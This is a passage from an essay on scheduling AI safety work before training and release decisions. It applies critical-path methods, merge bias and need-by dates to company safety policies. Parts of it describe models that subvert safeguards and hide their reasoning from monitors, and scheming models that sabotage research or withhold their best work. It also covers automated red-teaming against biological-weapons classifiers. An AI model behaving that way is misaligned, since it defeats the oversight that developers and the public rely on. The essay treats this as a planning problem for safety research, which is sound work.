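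Although OpenAI withheld the model, it still hoped, according to thezvi, to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning and for future models in the GPT-6 series. That training would have to go through the training gate, where the company needs evidence that the new training will fix the problems instead of hiding them.

### Do the gates bind?

OpenAI's pauses show that it will sometimes accept a delay for safety. But the main pauses of 2026 followed incidents or worrying behaviour, and the company set many of its requirements afterwards. This is different from setting a requirement in advance and waiting until it is met. The hold on OpenAI's largest RL run came closer to that, because the company wanted more evidence of alignment before starting the run.

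OpenAI's own leaders also have the final say. Under the company's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The September guidelines give each senior reviewer a veto, which makes it harder for one enthusiastic executive to push a run through. But one of the reviewers leads research and may want the run to go ahead. thezvi supports letting many people block a run, and would add the board and members of the technical staff.

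thezvi called the guidelines a good list and a big improvement, but doubted that following all of them would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry was the habit of enumerating risks. As with a category table, a reviewer can check every item and still miss a risk that isn't on the list.

A company can also change a requirement before it takes effect. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set safety levels requiring stronger protections for more dangerous models. It promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the level 4 definition was incomplete. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original system and that its current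 policy contained capability thresholds for level 4. But the policy didn't include the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define before training level 3 models.

This promise in effect required Anthropic to wait for a result before proceeding. Anthropic had the right to revise a voluntary policy, and the newer system may have been better, but an auditor working from the 2023 version would have expected the company to wait for a result it no longer required. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic had described the change in a document linked from its website, but its main list of revisions didn't mention it.

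Version 3 of the policy, in force since February 24, 2026, made a larger change by dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*). The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain dated safety goals, and on Risk Reports.

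The exception exists because a pause by one company may not make the world much safer if an equally capable competitor carries on, and could even help the less careful company get ahead. OpenAI raised a similar concern in its November 30 post, which said that the company's September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

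One objection is that the exception removes the pledge in a close race, when a company will be most tempted to cut corners. If every leading company adopted the same exception and none had a significant lead, none would have to stop. According to Mathur, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Whether the company has to wait may therefore depend on whether a few months counts as a significant lead.

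This also makes an auditor's job harder, because under version 3 whether a training run waits for safety results depends partly on how far ahead Anthropic is. That lead can change even when the safety evidence doesn't.

Anthropic has nevertheless delayed a run since then. Mathur reported that it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Anthropic chose to wait even after weakening its pledge, but the weaker pledge gives outsiders less reason to count on it doing so again.

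Both companies want governments to make some of these requirements mandatory. Mathur describes a proposal by Amodei to require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release. This would make it harder for a company to waive its own rules, but regulators would still need a way to judge the evidence.

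thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 giving four outside organisations access to its work, but argues that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Even if they started on November 16, they would not finish until mid-March 2027. Their final conclusions could inform a decision to start training in January only if OpenAI delayed the run until then.

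## How do you find the chain of work that sets the finish date?

Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI is one task with one start date, so its end date is easy to work out. A release or a training run usually depends on many tasks, some of which can't start until others finish. The finish date depends on the critical path, which is the chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest. Engineers have had a standard way to find this chain since the late 1950s, when the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed the critical path method.

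DuPont's planners used to decide what had to happen, in what order, how long it would take and what it would cost all at once. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, separated these steps. Planners first list the tasks and their order, without dates. For each task, they ask what comes immediately before and after it, and what can happen at the same time. They then add durations and calculate a timetable.

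### Two passes through the network

The calculation goes through the network twice. The forward pass runs from start to finish and gives the earliest dates for each task. The backward pass runs from the deadline to the start and gives the latest dates that would still meet the deadline. For a task that takes d months:

- Earliest start = max(earliest finish of every task it needs), or 0 if it needs none
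- Earliest finish = earliest start + d
- Latest finish = min(latest start of every task that needs it), or the deadline if no task does
- Latest start = latest finish − d
- Float = latest start − earliest start

The first line has a maximum because a task can't start until its last input arrives. The third has a minimum because a task has to be ready for whichever later task needs it soonest. (Kelley and Walker drew tasks as arrows instead of nodes, but the arithmetic is the same.)

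Here is the calculation for pattern one of the seven-project example, with the release decision in month 18 as the deadline:

| Project | Months | Needs | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Latest finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Honesty tests | 6 | nothing | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B. Oversight protocol | 9 | nothing | 0 | 9 | −3 | 6 | −3 |
| C. Training study | 6 | A, B | 9 | 15 | 6 | 12 | −3 |
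| D. Interpretability check | 8 | nothing | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| E. Model audit | 4 | C, D | 15 | 19 | 12 | 16 | −3 |
| F. Monitoring | 7 | nothing | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| G. Safety review | 2 | E, F | 19 | 21 | 16 | 18 | −3 |

The forward pass still gives a finish of month 21. On the backward pass, the review has to start by month 16, so the audit has to start by month 12 and the training study by month 6. The oversight protocol would have to be ready by then. It takes nine months, so the team should have started it three months before the project began.

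The critical path is B, C, E, G, which takes 9 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 21 months. Each of these projects has a float of −3 months, but this is the same three-month overrun, so the company has to save only three months in total across the chain.

Float depends on the deadline. Kelley and Walker assumed a deadline no earlier than the earliest possible finish, so their critical tasks had zero float and no task had negative float. Measured against month 21, float would be 0 for tasks B, C, E and G, 3 for A, 7 for D and 12 for F.

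The honesty tests have a zero because they could currently run three months late without delaying anything. The training study is waiting for the oversight protocol anyway. Kelley and Walker called this slack free float. But if the tests ran late and the company then sped up the protocol, the plan would still miss month 18.

### Where extra staff would help

Extra staff on the interpretability check would not bring the finish date forward. Even if they cut the check from eight months to four, the audit would still wait for the training study until month 15, and the review would still end in month 21.

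As with the grant described earlier, cutting the oversight protocol from nine months to six meets the deadline. The honesty tests then become critical too, because the path A, C, E, G also takes 18 months. Cutting the protocol to five months would save no more time unless the company also sped up the tests. When Walker presented the method, he told a questioner from Boeing that compressing a schedule adds critical paths and that the old one stays critical.

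The method also includes a way to choose which tasks to speed up. Each task has a normal duration and a shorter "crash" duration that costs more. The planner shortens the critical tasks where saving a month costs least, recalculates, and repeats until the project can't get any shorter.

DuPont first tested this on a project to build a $10 million chemical plant, which involved 393 jobs. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. According to the calculation, the company could save two months at no extra cost, and another two for 1% more in variable direct costs. Kelley and Walker thought the first two months might simply reflect errors or padding in the original estimate. They also thought a manager who was told to save four months and didn't have the calculation would have rushed every job and paid many times more.

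The result about deliveries is the most relevant to an auditor. DuPont's usual planners had already listed the deliveries they considered critical. The test team ignored that list and put all 156 design and delivery items into the network. Seven were critical, and three of those were missing from the planners' list.

Kelley and Walker were reporting on their own invention, and DuPont didn't use the test schedule to run the project. So the three deliveries were critical according to the calculation, but nobody saw them hold up the plant. Maintenance at DuPont's Louisville works provides somewhat better evidence. The average shutdown there fell from 125 hours to 93 after the plant adopted the method, which Kelley and Walker attributed mainly to better analysis. But the comparison had no control group, and the plant's crews did much the same work several times a year.

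The basic calculation also assumes there are enough people. In one case, a schedule needed 27 mechanics when only eight were available, and allowing for the shortage made the critical path about 20% longer. In pattern one, if the same team has to do the honesty tests and the oversight protocol one after the other, the training study can't start until month 15 and the review ends in month 27. Two alignment projects could also delay each other by competing for computing power, even if neither needs the other's results.

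### When durations are uncertain

So far each project has had a single, known duration. Suppose instead that a study needs two results, and that each is independently equally likely to take six or twelve months. There is a one in four chance that both take six months. Otherwise, the study has to wait until month 12. The average wait is (6 + 12 + 12 + 12) / 4 = 10.5 months, even though each result takes nine months on average.

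The early planning system PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique) had this bias. The US Navy developed it for the Polaris missile programme, which involved about 3,000 contractors and agencies. The people responsible for each task gave optimistic, most likely and pessimistic estimates of its duration. PERT calculated an average and a measure of spread from these estimates, but it used only the averages to work out the expected dates.

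Kelley and Walker pointed out in 1959 that this makes the calculated dates too early. They proposed using the whole range of possible durations at each step instead. A single chain of tasks has no such bias, because the averages add up correctly. The bias is worst when several parallel chains have about the same average length and very uncertain durations. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* discusses a real case where the bias was so large that a manager would have thought a very poor chance of finishing on time was a very good one.

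The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, calls the extra risk "merge bias" because it arises where parallel paths merge. In an example from GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, two tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%. With a third such test, the chance that all finish on time falls to 22%.

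Real projects can have far more merging paths. GAO found that one milestone for a Coast Guard ship had 57 predecessors and was already five days behind. If each predecessor had an independent 99% chance of being on time, the chance that all 57 would be on time is 56%. Similarly, if a safety case needs ten answers and each has an independent 90% chance of arriving before the release decision, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

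These percentages assume that the delays are independent. If two results are late for the same reason, such as a shortage of computing power, they tend to be late together, which reduces merge bias. If both results always take the same time, either six months or twelve, the average wait for both is nine months again. But a shared cause can also delay several tasks in the same chain, which makes very long overruns more likely.

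For larger networks, planners use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random duration for each task from its range, runs the forward pass, records the finish date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that finish by month 18 is the estimated chance of meeting the deadline. The computer can also count how often each task is on the critical path, so planners can see which tasks are most likely to delay the project.

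Uncertainty can change which fix is best. The company could also have met month 18 by cutting the training study from six months to three and leaving the oversight protocol at nine. Suppose that the honesty tests and the protocol each have an independent 40% chance of running three months over, and everything else goes to plan:

- If the company cuts the protocol, the study has to start in month 6, so both the tests and the protocol have to be on time. The chance is 36%.
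- If it cuts the study, the study can start as late as month 9. The tests can then run over without doing any harm, and the plan is on time whenever the protocol is. The chance is 60%.

Without the uncertainty, both fixes give month 18.

### Why project managers keep a list as well

Project managers who draw a network still keep a list by category, usually a work breakdown structure, which divides what the project has to deliver into smaller and smaller parts. For example, GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) divides a house into start-up and construction. Construction includes framing, and framing includes installing the first-floor joists. The network schedule then gives the order and the dates.

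GAO wants the work breakdown and the schedule to match. Every item in the breakdown needs at least one activity in the schedule, or nobody has planned to do it. Every activity in the schedule must belong to an item in the breakdown, or it is outside the agreed work. A planner who looked only at the network of scheduled activities could leave out a house's roof and still calculate a consistent finish date.

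A work breakdown structure lists what one project must deliver, so an item with no work devoted to it is a gap in the plan. The Shallow Review's categories instead describe what the whole field of alignment research is doing, and there may be no plan that needs work in an empty category.

GAO also looks for missing links between activities, because a single missing link can make the dates wrong throughout the schedule. As a rule, every activity except the first should have a predecessor, and every activity except the last should have a successor. Checking for this catches some mistakes, such as the planner of pattern one forgetting that the training study needs the oversight protocol. The forward pass would then give month 18, and the plan would seem to be on time. But no other project needs the protocol, so it would have no successor, and the check would reveal the error.

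Other missing links would pass this check. Suppose the monitoring team needs a model from the training study before it can start. Monitoring would then run from month 15 to month 22, the review would end in month 24, and the critical path would be B, C, F, G. In the original table, monitoring starts with the project and leads to the review, so nothing seems to be missing. The only hint is monitoring's float of nine months, the highest in the table. GAO treats unreasonably high float as a sign that links may be missing or wrong. But some tasks do have plenty of time, so the planner would have to ask the monitoring team whether a link is missing.

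In one of GAO's cases, the US Department of Homeland Security had a schedule for each of its seven programmes for watching the Arizona border, but no master schedule. Officials said they didn't need one because the programmes were separate. But the programmes shared staff, which contributed to delays, and the department was poorly placed to see how a change in one programme would affect the overall plan.

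GAO's guide is expert advice, not the result of an experiment. GAO wrote it with specialists from government, industry and universities, and took public comments for two years. Its cases come from GAO's own audits, so they illustrate well what goes wrong, but they don't show how much time the recommended practices save.

### Research with unknown durations, or no result at all

Building a house is much more predictable than alignment research. Kelley and Walker thought schedules with uncertain durations would be useful for applied research "directed toward a well-defined objective". But they couldn't find a satisfactory way to measure how critical each task would be.

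DuPont's maintenance crews had a milder version of the problem, since they didn't know exactly what work a reactor needed until they opened it. Planners prepared a library of typical schedules, usually fewer than twelve, and chose the closest one. They relied on the slack in non-critical jobs to absorb surprises. This worked because most jobs came up at every shutdown, and most of the others came up at least 90% of the time. Alignment researchers have no such library for problems like proving that debate rewards honest answers.

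If nobody can estimate how long a project will take, the planner can ask how long it could take without delaying the plan. In pattern one, the interpretability check can take up to 12 months without delaying the month-18 decision. Researchers may be able to say whether they expect to need more than a year, even if they can't give a date. For the oversight protocol, the limit is six months. If the team's guesses range from eight months to two years, the plan is late whichever guess is right, so the company can change it without waiting for a better estimate.

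Distant work can be scheduled in less detail. GAO reviewed an accounting system for the US Air Force whose managers had published a roadmap with target dates but left several later releases out of the schedule. The managers said they didn't know the detailed activities that far in advance for some of this work. GAO suggested entering distant work as large, loosely defined blocks and breaking them down later. A research planner can do the same, as long as nobody mistakes a block labelled "solve obfuscated arguments, 12 months" for a well-supported forecast.

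Tasks can also fail. GAO's *Probabilistic Branching* notes that schedules often assume tests will succeed, although experience suggests otherwise. After a failure, the team has to find the cause, plan a fix, carry it out and test again. The planner can add these steps to the schedule as a branch with a given probability. In GAO's house example, there is a 30% chance that a dispute over defects will delay the owner's acceptance by 40 working days.

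Suppose that, in the plan with the oversight protocol cut to six months, there is a 30% chance that the model audit finds a serious problem and the company has to repeat the training study and the audit once. Repeating them adds ten months, so the review has a 70% chance of ending in month 18 and a 30% chance of ending in month 28. The average is month 21, but the plan would not finish then in either case. The company would do better to decide in advance what it will do in month 16 if the audit finds a problem.

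Some research questions are harder still, because they may never be answered. An average finish date is meaningless for these questions, since the work never finishes in some outcomes. The planner can still estimate the chance of having the result by the deadline.

Having alternatives improves that chance. Kelley and Walker's method requires every task leading to a point to finish before work can continue, so it has no way to show that any one of them would be enough. A planner can add this condition by using the minimum of their finish times instead of the maximum in the forward pass. For the two results that each take six or twelve months, the average wait is 7.5 months if either is enough and 10.5 months if both are needed.

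### Research that loops back

Although a schedule can't contain loops, design work often involves them. In *The design structure system*, Steward (1981) wrote that designing a system means settling many things that depend on one another, and that conventional planning methods such as the critical path don't deal with this. Planners have to decide where to use an estimate to get started and how to repeat the work afterwards.

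The tool that came out of this work is the design structure matrix, a square table with the same tasks in its rows and columns. Suppose that the team in pattern one can't finish the oversight protocol until it knows how models try to get around it, which it will learn from the training study. But the study needs a protocol to test. Four of the seven projects are enough to show the loop. An X means that the project in the row needs the one in the column:

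| | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Honesty tests | – | | | |
| B. Oversight protocol | | – | X | |
| C. Training study | X | X | – | |
| E. Model audit | | | X | – |

If the team does the projects in the order listed, an X below the diagonal means a project needs something from an earlier one, which is fine. An X above the diagonal means it needs something that doesn't exist yet. The planner reorders the projects to remove as many of these as possible, but here no order removes them all. If the training study came first, it would be missing the protocol.

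The planner then has to break the loop by removing one of the dependencies, which Mastering Complexity's *Tearing Circuits* calls tearing. The team could guess how models will try to get around the protocol, write a first version, run the study, then revise the protocol and study it again. If the planner enters each round as a separate task, the loop is gone and the forward and backward passes work as before.

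It helps to break the loop at an input that the team can guess fairly well, or where a bad guess does little harm. Shorter rounds also help. If the first round takes the original 9 + 6 months and the second takes 3 + 3, the audit can't start until month 21 and the review ends in month 27. If each protocol version and each study took three months, the team would finish two rounds by month 12 and the review would end in month 18. This faster schedule assumes that the first study can do without the honesty tests, which won't be ready until month 6.

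*Organizing the Tasks in Complex Design Projects* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1989) used a variation of Steward's matrix to look for better task orders in product development. According to Scientific American's *The Design Structure Matrix*, most applications have been in design and engineering management. An engineer who guesses an aircraft's weight to choose its engines can usually expect the next guess to be closer. Alignment researchers can't count on this, because a model trained not to use one workaround may find another. The matrix records the loop but not how many rounds it will take, so any finish date still depends on a guess about that number.

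## When does work in a covered area arrive too late?

Even a good estimate of a finish date doesn't show whether a result will be late. That depends on when somebody needs it. This is usually some time before the decision itself, because engineers have to build the result into their systems and reviewers have to check that it works there. The need-by date is the latest date at which a result is still of use to a given gate:

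need-by date = decision date − time to put the result into use − time to review it

If the researchers expect to finish later than this, the difference is the timing gap.

Suppose a company plans to start a large RL run on March 1, 2027, and wants a monitor that catches models tampering with their own rewards. Researchers expect to have a working method by January 11, 2027. Engineers need ten weeks to build it into the training system, and reviewers then need six weeks to test it, so the method has to be ready sixteen weeks before the run, by November 9, 2026. If the researchers finish when they expect to, the method will be nine weeks late, even though the run will still be seven weeks away.

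The same method would be early for a later gate. If the company plans to release the model on September 6, 2027, and the engineers and reviewers need as long as before, the need-by date is May 17 and the researchers have 18 weeks to spare. An auditor who gives a project a need-by date therefore has to say which decision the date is for.

The company could close the nine-week gap by postponing the run to May 3. It could also have the reviewers test each part of the monitor as soon as the engineers finish it. If the whole review fits inside the ten weeks of engineering, the need-by date moves to December 21 and the gap shrinks to three weeks. When Anthropic postponed its pretraining run by at least six weeks, researchers had that much longer to produce any safety result for the run, whether or not Anthropic was waiting for that particular result.

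Shortening the review can weaken the evidence. Anthropic (2023) gives a small example in the notes it has added to its Responsible Scaling Policy since the first version. In 2024, the company reported finishing a round of capability evaluations three days after its three-month limit. The delay had given staff time to get better at drawing out what the models could do. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change probably improves the tests, but it also gives a model more time to pass a dangerous threshold before anyone checks.

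### Anthropic's roadmap as a schedule

Few AI companies publish dates for their safety work, which makes the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* by Anthropic (2026) unusually helpful. Anthropic hopes that public dates will act as a "forcing function" for work that many departments have to do together. These were its goals on October 19, 2026:

| Area | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators embedded in AI companies | December 15, 2026 |
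| Safeguards | A system that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement | January 1, 2027 |
| Cross-cutting | Central records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems check for threats | January 1, 2027 |
| Policy | Options for targeting the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why Anthropic won't propose any | January 15, 2027 |
| Security | A strong majority of a list of improvements across the company | July 1, 2027 |
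| Alignment | None at present | None |

The roadmap also comes close to setting a deadline. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, "as soon as early 2027", its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have met most of its goals by then.

The security target comes later. If AI systems reached this level on January 1, the gap would be six months; if they reached it at the end of March, three. A delay in security would be serious here because anyone who stole such a model would have the equivalent of a large research team.

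Anthropic hasn't contradicted itself, though. It referred to "most" of its goals, and its list of what it expects to have finished leaves out the company-wide security improvements. "As soon as" also refers to the early end of a range, and if the systems reach this level in October 2027, there is no gap. July 1 is the date for a strong majority of the improvements, so many of them should be in place earlier. Outsiders can't check which ones will come last, because the public version of the roadmap is partly redacted.

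It may also be hard to tell when the level has been reached. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A company that might not notice when the level is reached has good reason to base its need-by dates on the early end of the range.

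The dates in the table also mark different stages of the work. The security improvements should be working by July 1. The policy proposals should be on Anthropic's website by January 15, but governments would still have to debate them, pass laws and find people to enforce them. The policy work will probably take much longer to protect anyone, even though its target date is earlier.

### What happened to the earlier goals

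Anthropic also keeps a log of changes to the roadmap, so an auditor can compare the plan with what happened. By April 2, 2026, the company had met two goals, launching its "moonshot" security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Both were intermediate steps, since launching a project doesn't protect a model and leadership still had to decide what to do about the report. Staff finished the report on March 29. On May 5, 37 days later, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't set a separate goal for data retention because other internal processes would advance that work. This gives some idea of how long it can take to get from a finished document to a decision.

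The moonshot research was then delayed. One project looks at what would happen if Anthropic worked under extreme security, including on isolated networks. The other looks for ways to verify that outputs come from a specific set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On May 5, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from May 15 to September 30 because it wanted the same resources for the company-wide security improvements. In October, it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the phase's goals. It had built prototypes for both projects but had put little work into physical security controls for the extreme security project.

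Anthropic announced in October that it had met the red-teaming goal, about ten weeks before the target date of January 1, 2027.

The alignment goal has no successor with a date. It had committed Anthropic to several practices for keeping its models in line with Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how they should behave. Anthropic is retiring it "in its current form" while it considers which alignment goals are most effective. Its alignment assessments continue, and so does its promise to publish the Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. It stopped running one check routinely, a review of samples of training data, because the check had found nothing that other reviews were missing. It also admits that it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. (It did this with "model organisms", which are models that researchers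 deliberately train to have a flaw.)

The retired goal was mostly a set of things to keep doing, though dropping a check that finds nothing new is reasonable, and a vague goal with a date might be worse than none. To plan for early 2027, an auditor would want to know what the alignment assessments must be able to detect by the time AI systems can do the work of a research team, and when the assessments will be able to detect it. The roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits among what Anthropic expects to have in place by then, but it doesn't specify what the audits must achieve. So nobody outside the company can calculate a timing gap for alignment, even though a category-based audit would correctly mark alignment as covered.

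### Why slow work may have to start first

When Anthropic moved its resources in May, it chose many smaller improvements over a slow and uncertain project. Climate economists have studied a similar choice for years using a marginal abatement cost curve, a chart with one bar for each way of cutting emissions. A bar's width shows how much the measure could cut by a given year, and its height shows the cost per tonne. Analysts arrange the bars from cheapest to most expensive.

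According to the World Bank's *Decarbonizing Development* (2015), these curves leave out how long each measure takes, so people often misread them as instructions to do the cheapest things first. A funder who relies on a category table can make a similar mistake.

Vogt-Schilb, Hallegatte and de Gouvello (2014), in *Marginal Abatement Cost Curves and Quality of Emission Reductions*, examined how this mistake could affect Brazil. They started with a World Bank curve for 2010 to 2030 and accounted for how fast the country could carry out each measure. They then compared two plans for 2010 to 2020, one in which a 10% cut in emissions by 2020 was the end goal and one in which it was a step towards a 20% cut by 2030.

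Both plans cut emissions by the same amount by 2020. The plan that stopped at 2020 spent more on cheap improvements to oil refineries, which can only cut emissions by a limited amount. The plan that looked ahead to 2030 put more into subways, trains and waterways, which cost more and take longer to build. A country that followed the 2020 plan would reach its first target on time but could no longer reach the second. The working paper *Long-Term Mitigation Strategies and Marginal Abatement Cost Curves* makes a slightly weaker claim, that the later targets become impossible or too expensive to reach.

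A simpler, invented case shows how this happens. A country wants to cut its annual emissions by 5 million tonnes by year 5 and by 12 million tonnes by year 10. It can cut 5 million tonnes at any time with cheap measures. New railways could eventually cut another 10 million, but each year the country can build only enough of them to add 1 million tonnes to the annual cut.

- If it does the cheap measures first and starts on the railways after year 5, it has cut 5 million tonnes by year 5 and 10 million by year 10. It misses the second target.
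- If it starts with the railways and saves the cheap measures for later, it has also cut 5 million tonnes by year 5. By year 10, it can have cut 15 million.

To reach 12 million tonnes, the country needs at least 7 million from railways, which take seven years to build. It has to start building them by the end of year 3. It can meet the year 5 target whether or not it starts by then, so checking that target won't reveal a late start.

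The same result holds in more general models. In *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte added the "cost in time" of each measure to the usual curves. They found that if the goal is to keep total emissions over several decades below a limit, it makes sense to begin some of the expensive measures before using up the cheap ones. A later paper with almost the same title, Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017), concluded that a long-term strategy should start with significant investment in the short term. Early investment can make new technology cheaper, but according to a summary on the economics site VoxEU, it can make sense to start in the most expensive and difficult sectors even if no technology is expected to improve.

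These results come from models, and the same few people produced most of them. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte also co-wrote the World Bank's report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Nobody has compared the plans for Brazil in practice. Still, the main point requires little more than arithmetic. If a measure can only proceed so fast, it must start by a certain date to finish on time, regardless of how cost-effective it looks.

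Waiting also means the remaining work has to go faster. The World Bank estimates that limiting warming to 2°C would require global emissions to fall by less than 4% a year after a 2015 peak, but by 5% to 8% a year after a 2025 peak. The fastest any country had cut its emissions outside an economic collapse was 4.5% a year, in France during its nuclear build-up. When a plan relies on a team catching up later, it helps to check whether any team has worked at the pace required.

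### Applying this to research

Research differs from cutting emissions in two ways. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide at a refinery does as much good as avoiding a tonne by building a railway, but an interpretability result can't replace a missing proof. Engineers also know that a railway will work, whereas a research project may fail after years of work. A slow project is therefore worth starting early only if somebody needs the result and the project has a reasonable chance of producing it.

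Where both are true, a simple rule is to start with the project that has the earliest need-by date. Suppose one team has two projects. The quick one takes three months and is needed by month 18. The slow one takes twelve months and is needed by month 12. If the team does the slow one first, it finishes that in month 12 and the quick one in month 15, both on time. A funder might prefer the quick one first, since it gives a result sooner and may be worth more per month of work, but the slow one would then finish in month 15, three months late.

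When a single team's projects don't depend on each other, doing them in order of need-by date keeps the worst delay as small as possible. If two neighbouring projects are in the wrong order, swapping them lets the more urgent one finish earlier. The other then finishes when the urgent one used to, but its need-by date is later, so it is less late than the urgent one was. The swap therefore can't increase the worst delay, and the planner can repeat it until all the projects are in order.

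The rule accounts only for delay, not for how much each result matters. If the team can't finish everything in time, dropping one project may be better than delivering all of them a little late.

Anthropic's decision in May 2026 can be defended in these terms. It doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. If they can't be ready by then, quicker security improvements are the better choice for that deadline. But there will be later deadlines, and slow work that is too late for 2027 may be what the company needs in 2029. For this reason, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues recommend that governments look for the cheapest measures and also work backwards from the long-term goal to find the ones that have to start early. Anthropic had done some of this backward planning by October, when it had explored which of the systems it would have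 to change for isolated networks had the longest lead times.

### Handing research to AI systems

All of this assumes that research takes about as long as it does now. AI systems that could do alignment research might shorten many of the durations, but people would first need good reason to trust the systems' work, so the benefit of automation depends partly on the order in which research is done.

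The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two milestones in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The first is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term he takes from Jan Leike), where AI systems safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. The second is "hand-off", where people no longer play a meaningful part in making sure that the research is safe or good. A company could reach an alignment MVP and still have people check the work as it comes out, stepping in only when they find a problem.

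Like Leike, Carlsmith thinks an alignment MVP is much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. It can't be harder, because an aligned superintelligence could itself do alignment research. If people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build an MVP first and use its help. They may be able to build an MVP even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence on their own.

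Before a company relies on an AI system's research, it has to be able to tell good research from bad. It can check the research itself, or it can check the system that produced it, for example by studying how the system behaves in other situations or what goes on inside it. Carlsmith points out that people who review a colleague's work check the argument, but also have good evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. They may not have that evidence for an AI system, so they need better ways of checking the work itself.

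How hard this is depends on the kind of research. Some work has a simple score, such as how well a model predicts text. Much of alignment research is more like ordinary science, where experiments can show that an idea is wrong. But some of it is conceptual, such as judging a threat model or an overall strategy, where people can do little except think and argue. Carlsmith is least confident about automating conceptual work, so he would automate experimental work first and use it to run huge numbers of experiments on oversight, interpretability and detecting dishonest models. These would improve the checks that people need before they can trust AI systems with conceptual work.

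Scheming makes this harder. A scheming model pretends to cooperate while it pursues power, and might sabotage research or hold back its best work. Carlsmith discusses three ways to proceed: using models that aren't schemers in the first place, finding and removing the scheming, or using possible schemers only for work that people can check very thoroughly. He finds the third option frightening and would use it only temporarily, if at all. It also suits experiments and formal proofs much better than conceptual work.

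One weak point in this order is that it may be circular. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can reach an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If they do need such advances, and need a lot of AI help to make them, they would have to get that help from something else, because they wouldn't have an alignment MVP yet. Some people think only conceptual work matters. Carlsmith replies that people learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors largely through work they could test. But engineers could try again after a failed rocket test, and it isn't clear how many failures a developer of superintelligence could survive.

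### What automation speeds up

Anthropic's red-teaming result is an example of automation changing a schedule. The company built a system that attacks its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests about biological weapons. It compared the system with bug bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11, 2026, and rewarded people for finding ways past the classifiers. The comparison paired each of eight bounty questions with each of three generations of classifiers. According to Anthropic, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

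Anthropic ran this comparison itself and hasn't yet published the detailed account it promised. The task also has a fairly clear measure of success, so it is close to the kind of work Carlsmith expects to be easiest to automate. The result is weak evidence about whether an AI system could judge a safety case.

The effect on a whole schedule is smaller than the change from weeks to hours suggests. Suppose red-teaming a new safeguard takes eight weeks, fixing the problems takes four, putting the fixed version into use takes six, and the final review takes two. If the red-teaming now takes two days, it is 28 times as fast. But the total falls only from 140 days to 86. In general, if a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the new total, as a share of the old one, is:

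1 − p + p/k

With p = 0.4 and k = 28, this is about 0.61. Even if red-teaming took no time, it would be 0.6. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

The saving is larger when the team has to repeat the work. If it has to test and fix the safeguard three times before putting it into use, the total falls from 308 days to 146. Quick tests may therefore help most with problems where nobody knows how many rounds will be needed.

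Other steps won't speed up in the same way. Carlsmith gives the example of models that turn out to be schemers after ordinary pretraining. Researchers would have to try many kinds of pretraining, and those experiments could quickly need a lot of computing power, however fast the AI researchers think. OpenAI noticed some failures of its long-running model only when employees were using it. Builders need time to install physical security in data centres, and legislators need time to act. A senior reviewer with a veto over a training run also needs long enough to understand what she is approving.

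Automation can also bring the need-by date forward. The same AI systems could speed up work on new capabilities, and Anthropic says that this could make AI progress too fast for governance and safety measures to keep up with. Suppose the safety work for a gate and the capability work that leads to it would each take twelve months. AI systems can do eight months of the safety work and ten months of the capability work, and they do it four times as fast:

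- Safety work: 4 + 8/4 = 6 months
- Capability work: 2 + 10/4 = 4.5 months

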